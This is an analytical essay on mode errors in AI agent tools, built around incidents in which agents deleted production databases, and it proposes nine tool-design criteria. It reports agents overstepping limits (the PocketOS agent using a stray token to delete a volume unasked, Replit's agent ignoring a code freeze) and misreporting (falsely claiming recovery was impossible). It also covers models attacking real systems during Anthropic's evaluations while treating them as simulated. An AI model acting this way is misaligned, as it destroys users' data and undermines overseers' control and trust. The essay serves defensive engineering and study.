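Agent A had just confirmed its folder, as a careful agent should, but it still made a mode error in the strict sense because its command would have been right in that folder. Airline crews have a similar problem when one pilot changes a mode without telling the other.

Not every race leads to a mode error. An agent might see that an invoice is unpaid, then pay it after a colleague has already done so. The payment command does the same thing it would have done before the colleague paid, but the agent is wrong about whether the payment is still needed, as with the second welcome message.

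The risk grows with the length of the gap and how often other people or programs change the state. If relevant changes happen at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is 1 − e^(−λt). At six changes an hour, the chance is about 1.5% over the nine seconds in the example. If the harness asks a person to approve the deletion and the person takes ten minutes to answer, the chance rises to 63%. Approval can therefore make this kind of error more likely, unless the agent or the tool checks again after the person approves. Ordinary programs face the same race, but their gaps often last milliseconds. A language model takes longer because it has to read the result of the check and write its next call.

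Studies of language-model agents have measured little of this. Mansoor and colleagues' simulator included conflicts with other processes, at probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%, but they report results for all four faults together. Their conflicts also make the call fail because the data has changed, which is less dangerous than in the shared shell, where the call succeeds. PlanBench-XL does not cover races, because Liu and colleagues chose the faulty tools before each run started. Neither experiment shows how often agents act on an outdated check, or how much damage they cause when they do.

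The ways to close the gap between checking and acting don't depend on those numbers, because they follow from how a race condition works. Checking again just before acting shortens the gap, but to close it, the tool has to check and act in one step that nothing can interrupt. For example, the agent might send a precondition with its call, such as "change this record only if it is still version 7". If a colleague has saved version 8 in the meantime, the tool refuses the change, and the agent can read the new version before deciding what to do.

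Another method is a lock, which prevents anyone else from changing the data until the agent has finished. Locks suit short operations. An agent that holds one while it waits for a person's approval blocks everyone else's changes. If the agent crashes, somebody has to release the lock.

Agents can also avoid sharing state. If agents A and B each have their own shell, B's `cd` has no effect on A. Separate copies of a project's files also keep the agents from affecting each other, although someone has to combine the changes later. A full path would have protected agent A from the change of directory, but it would not have protected anything valuable that agent B put into Builds/Xcode during those nine seconds. That requires a lock, a separate copy or a precondition on the folder's contents.

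## Acting on the wrong environment: deleted databases and live systems

Software teams usually run several copies of the same system. Programmers try out changes in a development copy, test them in a staging copy that resembles the real system, and then release them to production, the live copy that customers use. An agent that mistakes production for one of the other copies can destroy a company's records with a command that would have been harmless in testing.

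The copies accept the same commands by design. *X. Dev/prod parity*, a chapter of the Twelve-Factor App guidelines for web applications, recommends keeping the three environments as similar as possible, down to the type and version of the database, because small differences cause code that passed its tests to fail in production. Another chapter, *III. Config*, recommends storing everything that varies between copies, including database addresses and passwords, in environment variables, which are named settings outside the code. The code is then identical everywhere, and the settings determine which database it changes.

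This is sensible engineering, but it turns the target into a mode. On Replit, a platform where people build apps with an agent's help, the development and production databases both use a variable named `DATABASE_URL`, with a different value in each environment. Replit's documentation also warns that another variable, `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT`, can have the value "production" in the development workspace, because it describes Replit's own platform, not the user's app. An agent that checked this variable while in development could wrongly conclude that it was in production.

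Prisma, which makes database software, describes how an agent dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field. The project's settings file pointed at production, and Prisma's tool did not check for this. The tool's safety warnings also did little to stop agents, because when a warning halted an unattended run, the error message included the option that would bypass it.

### An engineer on the wrong server

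People made this kind of error long before agents did. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted about 300 GB of data from the company's live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the site had a primary database server and a secondary that kept a copy of its data. Under heavy load, the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to empty its data folder and copy everything across again. One of them emptied the folder, but the copying program hung without useful output. At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the secondary's folder again, but mistakenly emptied the one on the primary.

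This was a mode error in the strict sense. The two servers' addresses, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one digit. The job required deleting that folder on one of the servers, so neither excess permission nor disobedience explains the loss. The copying program also contributed, because it normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data, and the engineers did not know this.

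The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake. GitLab then found that a second mode error had left it without daily backups. Its software chose which version of the backup program to run by looking for a database folder. The backup ran on a server with no such folder, so the software chose version 9.2, which could not back up a version 9.6 database. The mail system rejected the resulting error messages. GitLab restored the site from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier for testing, but it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

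GitLab's planned fixes included a command prompt that distinguishes more clearly between servers and environments. It preferred this and easier recovery to blocking particular commands, reasoning that a safer `rm` would prevent only one of many ways to lose data.

### The state file at DataTalks.Club

An agent made a similar error on 26 February 2026 with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in that file without naming them, so the choice of state file is a mode.

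In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed the live DataTalks.Club course platform, which he runs, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file, Terraform's record of existing resources, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates.

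He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line program. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one describing the course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". Because the old state file was now in place, the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers instead of the duplicates described in the newer file.

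The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one table had nearly two million rows. The deletion also removed the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. Amazon found another copy in its own systems and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The agent had changed the mode itself, so the mode was not completely hidden. The agent's record presumably included the command that unpacked the archive, so it probably overlooked or misunderstood what it had done. Grigorev did not notice the change and let the agent continue because its reasoning sounded logical. That reasoning is useful evidence because the agent gave it before acting, and it is consistent with a state file that listed only the duplicates.

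Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains only part of it. The missing state file caused the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` deleted the live platform because Grigorev had since brought the file over from his old computer. If he had left it there, the command would have done roughly what he and the agent expected.

Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands and for relying on backups he had not fully tested. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and gone back to running the commands himself. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

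### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known case of 2026 is harder to classify. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found mismatched credentials. Without being asked to delete anything, it deleted a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, to fix the problem.

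The agent needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. The whole event took nine seconds.

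The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports give other dates. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon" and described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) files the event under 27 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

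*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response by Abdelwahab, confirms the request and the token's broad access. It adds that a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion through this programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface too.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but that its website did not make the choice clear. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging should have stopped the agent, but Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token that could only change domains.

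They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume, and he restored his service from a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports Crane's update that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

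The recovery partly depended on which command the agent had used. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer asked for the same kind of recovery after deleting data from inside a database. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself and Railway kept a snapshot for that situation.

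### How much of the PocketOS loss was a mode error

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. If this is accurate, the agent made the same basic mistake as GitLab's engineer, who deleted live data while meaning to delete something expendable.

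GitLab's engineer, however, typed a command whose target depended on the current server. The PocketOS agent's call was modeless with respect to the environment, because it specified a volume by its identifier and would have deleted that volume whichever environment the agent was working in. The agent was wrong about what the identifier referred to. Some state was still hidden, since a string such as `3d2c42fb` does not show whether a volume belongs to staging or production, and the token's text did not show what it gave access to. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent obtained the identifier, so it may have confused two volumes or found one that both environments used.

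Several other changes could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent had known that the volume held production data | It might have spared that volume, but could still have deleted a staging volume without being asked |
| The agent had asked Crane about the mismatched credentials | No deletion |
| The token had worked only in staging | Railway would have refused the request |
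| The request had triggered the dashboard's 48-hour delay | Crane could have undone the deletion |
| PocketOS had kept a recent backup with another provider | The same deletion, but a much smaller loss |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes "overeager" behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource was used only for testing. The PocketOS agent appears to have done both. An incident in Anthropic's internal log began similarly, when an agent met an authentication error and started searching settings files for other tokens.

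It is less clear than Crane suggests that the agent disregarded its instructions. He emphasises that it admitted breaking its safety rules, but the rule it quoted at greatest length prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. By its own account, the agent did break another rule, which was never to guess. Regardless of the rules, deleting even a staging volume went well beyond the task.

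Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements together. His most useful argument is that instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems the model operates have to enforce the limits. In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News discussion that Crane started, one commenter agreed that prompts are not a strong control but blamed most such stories on people negligently giving agents too many privileges. An article published by O'Reilly treats AI as amplifying existing problems, not causing them.

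An earlier loss supports the view that Railway's interface was dangerous for people too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had two volumes attached at the same location and tried to remove one. The customer used the same `volumeDelete` operation as in the PocketOS case and chose the volume with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*). The post does not mention an agent.

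Hidden state can explain why the PocketOS agent deleted production data instead of test data, but not why it was deleting data at all. The token's broad permissions were probably the most important cause that PocketOS or Railway could have changed in advance, because a narrower token would have blocked the request whether or not the agent had identified the environment correctly.

### One database for testing and live data

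The July 2025 deletion at SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, also involved confusion between environments, by people as well as the agent. SaaStr was using Replit's agent to build an app when the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned nothing.

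The preview and live versions of SaaStr's app shared a database, although SaaStr had assumed they used different ones. Replit later confirmed, in an announcement reproduced by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, another user asked whether the next update would overwrite live data, and a reply explained that Replit did not directly support separate databases.

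Because there was only one database, the agent had no environment setting to misread. A command to delete a table would have deleted live data even in the preview. The agent may have assumed, as SaaStr did, that a test copy existed, but the account does not establish this.

The agent's disregard for instructions is much clearer here than at PocketOS. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to live systems, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, as one user described Claude Code's Plan Mode.

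The agent also told SaaStr that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Replit now gives published apps a separate production database, which the agent can read but not modify. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, though Replit first flags any that could remove data and asks for approval. Separating the databases protects live data, but it also creates distinct development and production modes, which SaaStr had wrongly assumed already existed.

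### Live systems mistaken for simulations

An agent can also be wrong about its environment because somebody gave it false information. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into the computers of fictional companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions for some of these tests said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

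Anthropic initially concluded that the models had believed they were attacking part of a simulation. The attacks would then be mode errors, since they would have been acceptable in the exercise. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they had said. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly treated the attack as authorised because it assumed that the company, which had the same name as the fictional one, was part of the task.

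Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated while it published a harmful software package. Researchers later showed each tool result from that run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It had therefore received the information it needed but had interpreted it to fit what it was already doing.

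Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with edited tool results. At one point in the run, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without added signs of a real system and about 88% with them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This supports Norman's advice to display the state unambiguously, but it also shows that a model can suspect a target is real and still go ahead.

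A reminder's position also mattered. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restricting the task to named systems came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A warning about the environment at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches a dangerous command. Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models Anthropic tested, so these percentages may not apply to those models.

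### What incident reports can show

Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his company's product, but despite their opposing interests they agree that one request with that token immediately deleted a production volume. Their agreement is good evidence of how Railway's interface worked at the time. A single report can establish that such a deletion is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents delete the wrong volume, because nobody has counted how often they chose the right one.

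Anthropic's review of its security tests is unusual in reporting the total number of runs. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This is not an error rate, because the total includes runs in which the model may never have encountered a live system. The automated search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

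Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on sessions that a safety system had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. Because these sessions had been flagged, the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

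Publicity is also very uneven. According to ChatAI, Crane's post received 4.5 million views, while the thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* on Railway's support forum shows no replies. In that thread, johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a disk containing about 400 MB of backups of a production database. Cases where an agent chose the wrong environment but did no damage are even less likely to become public, so collections of incidents will overrepresent large losses.

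Details change as others retell a story. The OECD's summary, which it labels as AI-generated, and Computing's article both describe a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. An August 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes the error at issue here, a database command meant for a test copy that reached production. However, the entry relies on websites that summarise a developer's story, so it can't establish what the agent had seen or what its settings contained.

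Agents' explanations after the event deserve the least weight. Replit's agent was wrong about whether recovery was possible, and the Gemini CLI agent could only guess why its command had failed. Anthropic's experiments show how much such answers depend on how the question is put. When Mythos 5 was asked during replays whether its actions might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. That rose to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. The PocketOS agent's "confession" also answered a question from someone who already knew that the agent had done something terrible. The request to Railway shows which volume the agent deleted, but the confession is the only evidence that the agent thought it was a staging volume.

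## Criteria for tools that agents can use safely

Restricting agents' access would have prevented several of these losses. But an agent allowed to delete staging data can still mistake other data for staging data, and whether it notices in time depends on how its tools work. People dealt with this problem before agents did, so their remedies are a sensible place to start.

### Which human remedies carry over

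Sellen and colleagues distinguish feedback that a person can ignore, such as a pink screen, from feedback that is hard to ignore, such as the pressure of a pedal underfoot. An agent has no peripheral vision or muscles, so a flashing label doesn't help it unless the harness converts the label to input the model can read. But a harness can add a status line to every turn, and the model will process it each time, whereas a pilot may miss an indicator while looking elsewhere.

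*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested how much a status display helps. Simulated users took agents through a procurement project, cancelling some steps and mentioning finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each step once, unless the user ordered a repeat. With only the conversation, the open model Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error. An accurate checklist in every turn raised this to 55%. In one run, the model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then did it again. A direct instruction in each turn, for example that the step was already done, raised the rate to 84%, and adding software that blocked forbidden steps raised it to 98%. In these tests the model answered without reasoning first, and letting it reason narrowed the gaps considerably. A status line is useful, but it is a weak safeguard for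 a dangerous command.

For agents, the closest equivalent to the pedal that typists held down is an argument repeated in every call, such as a folder name that applies only to that call. Agents may also benefit from keeping a record themselves. In the procurement projects, a status list that the agent kept worked better than the accurate checklist it was shown, although this result reversed on another benchmark.

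Most people who deploy an agent cannot retrain the model, so their nearest substitute for training is the description of each tool. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services such as billing and email, with faults such as lost replies. Removing statements from the tool descriptions about how quickly changes became visible raised the share of runs with duplicate actions from 22% to 34%. Adding explicit warnings that a command was unsafe to repeat did not help.

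Forcing functions probably carry over best to agent tools, because a tool can compare the target named in a call with the system's actual state without inferring what the agent intends.

### From a selected environment to a named one

Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, written after MCP dropped its hidden sessions, gives a simple example. An agent wants the last 100 lines of an environment's log and makes two calls:

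```
select_environment("env_7f3a9c")
tail_logs(100)
```

Suppose an agent selects production with a setter tool, then calls `tail_logs(100)`, which reads from whichever environment is selected when it runs. If another call selects staging in between, or the harness retries an earlier selection after a timeout, `tail_logs(100)` returns the wrong log without an error. The agent might then conclude that a fault in production has gone away. A person asked to approve the `tail_logs(100)` call would have to look back through the session to find out which environment it will read from.

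The redesign removes `select_environment` and adds `list_environments`, which returns each environment's identifier and name, such as "Production" or "Staging". The agent chooses one and names it in the call:

```
tail_logs({ environmentId: "env_7f3a9c", lines: 100 })
```

The server rejects the call if it omits the environment or names one that does not exist or that the caller is not allowed to access. Otherwise it returns the log lines under a heading with the environment's name and identifier. In the earlier notation, the call's effect no longer depends on which environment is selected in s. The log can still change, and the agent can still choose the wrong environment.

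### Nine criteria and their tests

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes two ways to help an agent that can't tell which of two states a system is in. A designer can let the agent tell the states apart, or provide an action that is safe in both.

Wang tested several such features with three model families, keeping the task, model and fault the same. Features such as safe retries and version checks reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50. Each experiment paired a feature with the kind of fault it targets, so the results show that the features work, but not how often an ordinary agent would need them.

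The following criteria apply these ideas to mode errors. A call is consequential if running it in the wrong state would do enough harm to justify naming the target or checking the state first. Most calls that delete, overwrite, pay, send or publish are consequential.

| | Criterion | A tool passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consequential calls name their target, with no default | It rejects the call when the target is missing |
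| 2 | There are no setter tools | No call exists only to change what later calls mean |
| 3 | Lasting resources have handles with readable labels | An agent with no memory of the session can list the resources and tell them apart |
| 4 | Results state what the call acted on and the new state | Someone who sees only the result can tell what changed and where |
| 5 | Commands set values and do not toggle | Sending the command twice leaves the same setting as sending it once |
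| 6 | Calls can carry a precondition | It refuses, and changes nothing, if the condition has become false since the agent looked |
| 7 | Agents can read state without side effects | Every mode has a read call, and using it changes nothing, including what is selected |
| 8 | Errors separate done, not done and unknown, and retries are safe | Repeating a call after losing the reply produces one effect and returns the original result |
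| 9 | Unavoidable modes start safe, and the tool enforces them | A new session with an empty context window still cannot do what the safe mode forbids |

### Naming the target

Criterion 1 rules out defaults because an agent can rely on one without noticing, and a default that someone can change is itself a mode. Anthropic followed the same principle when it made an agent's file tools require full paths. A tool that can reach only one environment also meets the criterion if its name includes the environment, as in `tail_staging_logs`.

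Naming the environment in every call makes calls longer. If the name takes 20 tokens, 200 calls use 4,000 extra tokens. By comparison, Claude Code limits a single tool response to 25,000 tokens by default, according to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*. The added length is therefore small for most tools, though it may matter for one that an agent calls thousands of times.

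A more serious objection is that the agent may invent the target. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes research in which models tended to make up plausible values for required details that a user had left out, instead of asking. Requiring an argument can therefore lead the agent to make one up. The server can catch this only if the invented identifier matches nothing. If customers are numbered from 1 to 5,000, any guess in that range will match a real customer. Long random identifiers avoid this problem, but Anthropic reports that replacing them with meaningful names, or even simple numbers, made Claude more accurate at retrieval. An identifier such as `staging-7f3a` is a reasonable compromise, because it is readable and a wrong guess is unlikely to match anything.

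Better models do not necessarily write better tool calls. *Better Models* (Ronacher 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields to calls to an editing tool, while older Claude models did not. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 did this about 20% of the time. The problem disappeared when Ronacher turned on strict tool use, which appears to prevent the model from producing fields that the tool doesn't define. But strict checking cannot catch a call that uses a valid identifier for the wrong environment.

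An agent can also copy an identifier correctly from a misleading search result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. The shop's original lookup returned only the first match. When that match was the other customer, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Each call named the account, so criterion 1 did not prevent these errors.

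Zhao and colleagues tried three other lookups. The table gives results for 13 older models when the user could supply a street address, averaged over which customer came first.

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street address partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
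| No account until the user's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Without a second customer, agents completed 66.0% of tasks. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, provided the user gives the right street. Under the third design, agents asked users to choose between the partly hidden addresses, and so named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations, a drawback that the design's row does not show. A lookup that feeds a consequential call should therefore either show every match or ask for a detail that distinguishes them.

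### Setter tools and work that needs continuity

A setter tool adds a step that can fail unnoticed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents in a simulated workplace that had to switch from one colleague's message channel to another's. Some missed clear signs that the switch had failed and carried on, so they could mistake one colleague's new password for the other's. A `send_message` call that names the recipient needs no switch. Criterion 2 is inconvenient for a person who types 50 commands in one folder and would not want to name it 50 times. The repetition isn't a problem for an agent, but old programs such as shells were built around `cd`, and replacing it means wrapping or rewriting them.

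Some tasks need state that lasts between calls. Madabhushi's example is a shopping cart. A `checkout()` call with no arguments does not show which cart it applies to. Creating a cart should return a handle, such as `cart_123`, which later calls pass back. `create_cart` is not a setter tool, because it creates something and does not change what other calls mean.

Carts need readable labels because a user may have several open. "Birthday gifts, 3 items" and "Office supplies, 1 item" are easier to tell apart than two codes. The item count would also help with the leftover banana in ComplexMCP, because an agent that adds its first item and reads that the cart now holds two has a reason to check the contents.

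Handles require more work than a variable in the server's memory, because the server has to store each resource, eventually delete it, and verify that the caller owns it. Without the ownership check, anyone who learned a cart's identifier could check out that cart.

A handle also hides some state. A debugger pauses a running program so that a programmer can examine it. The handle `debug_42` identifies the debugging session, but the effect of the command to run the next line depends on where the program has stopped. Each result should therefore include the current line, and a caller could ask to continue only if the program is still at, for example, line 88. A database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, needs similar treatment. It also needs a time limit, because a forgotten transaction can block other users.

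*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes letting agents describe what they want instead of supplying an identifier. An agent can ask for "downtown branch", and the server finds the store or returns the possible matches. This reduces invented identifiers, but the server may choose the wrong store. Pan and Hou report that actions succeeded 91% of the time when the tool's confidence was above 0.8, which may be good enough for finding a store but is far too low for closing one. For consequential actions, it is safer for the agent to find the store by description first, then pass its identifier in a separate call.

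### Reporting and setting state

Criterion 4 requires the tool to read the new state from the system after it acts, not just repeat the request. The Cursor shell ran commands at the top of the project instead of in the folder named in the call, but it could still have reported the requested folder.

Fuller results use more of the context window. In an example from Anthropic, a detailed response to a search of Slack messages took 206 tokens and a concise one took 72. The concise version saved space partly by leaving out identifiers that later calls would need. A designer who shortens the result of a consequential action should cut the target's name and identifier last.

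Under criterion 5, `toggle_airplane_mode` would become `set_airplane_mode`, which takes "on" or "off". An agent that doesn't know the current setting can then safely send "off", much as experienced vi users press Escape to make sure they are in command mode. The tool can also correct the agent by replying that airplane mode was already off. However, setting a value can overwrite someone else's recent change, as with the limit that a colleague raised from 50 to 80.

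### Preconditions and conditional requests

A precondition prevents such overwriting by closing the gap between checking and acting, which *Mind the Gap* (2025) and other security research call "time of check to time of use". Not every system supports preconditions. Browsers, for example, give agents no way to check a page and click in a single step, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026).

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use, has a standard way to reject changes based on an outdated version of a record. When an agent fetches a record, the server can include a version label called an ETag, such as `"17"`. The agent then sends its change with the header `If-Match: "17"`. If the record is no longer at version 17, the server changes nothing and returns status 412, "Precondition Failed". Another header, `If-None-Match: *`, allows a change only if nothing exists at that address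 yet, which prevents a new file from replacing an existing one.

A version check can be too strict because it blocks an action after any change, even one that doesn't matter. Suppose an agent wants to release a saved copy of some data that has passed validation. The copy's version number goes up if someone updates an audit note or if the copy later fails validation, but only the failure makes the release unsafe. The tool can instead check the relevant conditions, for instance that the copy still passes validation and nobody has released it yet.

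*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compared these approaches on 16 operations in a real database, deliberately making another change just before the write. Checking first and then writing without a condition did harm in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without checking. Version checks and checks of specific facts both prevented all the harm that the researchers had written conditions for. However, version checks also blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe, while checks of specific facts blocked none.

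However, the checks of specific facts missed all five additional hazards that the written conditions did not cover. A version check is therefore better for rare and destructive operations, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. Checking specific facts suits frequent operations that designers understand well.

The harness should record the version number and supply it with each write, instead of asking the model to copy it. When the models supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a wrong number sometimes matched the new version. When the harness supplied it, no decisions did. The risk is probably lower with frontier models, since the models tested were small and some of them copied the number almost perfectly, but having the harness hold the number takes almost no effort.

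### Whether better models will simply check

Criterion 7 requires that an agent can check a mode before it acts, without the check changing anything. A mail tool fails if looking at a message marks it as read, because this destroys information that someone else may need. A file browser fails if looking inside a folder also selects it, because each check then creates a new mode. Meeting the criterion takes an additional call for each mode, and the call's description takes up room in the context window.

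The other criteria may matter less as models get better at using such calls, but they are still needed, because even a careful model has no particular reason to look for something that its tools conceal. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a search showed one matching record but reported that there were two. Of 36 older models, 23 acted on the record they could see in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never went ahead. But when the search gave no sign of a second record, they went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

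Checks can also return outdated information. The six strongest models in Li's tests almost always checked before repeating an action whose reply was lost, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. But when the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

Across several kinds of fault, agents produced duplicates less often with actions they could not check (13%) than with actions they could (28% to 31%). When they could not check, they usually asked a person. The services also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a read call should report how recent its information is.

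### Lost replies and idempotency keys

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out, then either never runs or runs an hour later. During that hour, every check gives the same result in both cases, so an agent that would resend the request within ten minutes in the first case will also resend it in the second, causing a duplicate. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay.

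An idempotency key lets a caller retry a request safely without knowing whether the first one ran, failed to arrive or is still on its way. The key is a unique label, such as `refund-8841`, that the caller attaches to the request and to every retry. The server records the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the recorded result and does nothing else. A well-designed server also rejects a request that has the same key but different details, since the caller has probably reused the key by mistake.

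When Li added idempotency keys to every action that was unsafe to repeat, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. Agents used a key in 98% of runs. In a test with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, 6% of runs still had duplicates when the software attached keys automatically, and runs took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes. Waiting an hour before checking left duplicates in 16% of runs, and runs took an average of 50 minutes.

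Software can use keys to recognise repeated actions, but this fails if the agent gives a repeated action a new key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write programs to shop and send messages. If a program fails at its third action, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent may repeat them when it rewrites the program. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of such recoveries do harm. When they asked a model to assign the keys itself, it often changed the key for a repeated action. In a small trial of 17 cases, the keys did not noticeably reduce harm.

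Software can instead calculate the key. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. But a retry that falls into the next time period gets a new key, and two genuine orders for the same item in one period get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov examined a similar method that uses only the action's details. It would have caught all the harmful actions in about half of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required. The most reliable method is for the harness to assign one key when the agent first decides to act and reuse it for every retry, although no key prevents an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

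Criterion 8 also covers error messages. "Request failed" doesn't make clear whether the action happened. The message should state that the action happened, that it did not happen, or that the outcome is unknown. For a group of actions, the tool should report the outcome of each one. The server has to store keys and results for as long as a retry might arrive, which is a modest burden for payments but may be excessive for trivial changes.

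### Modes that have to stay

Some modes are useful, such as a read-only mode for examining a live database. Criterion 9 requires a tool with such modes to start in the safer one and return to it after an interruption or restart. In the Builds/Xcode case, the interruption instead left the shell in a less safe state. A safer shell would have refused to delete anything by relative path until the agent had chosen a folder again.

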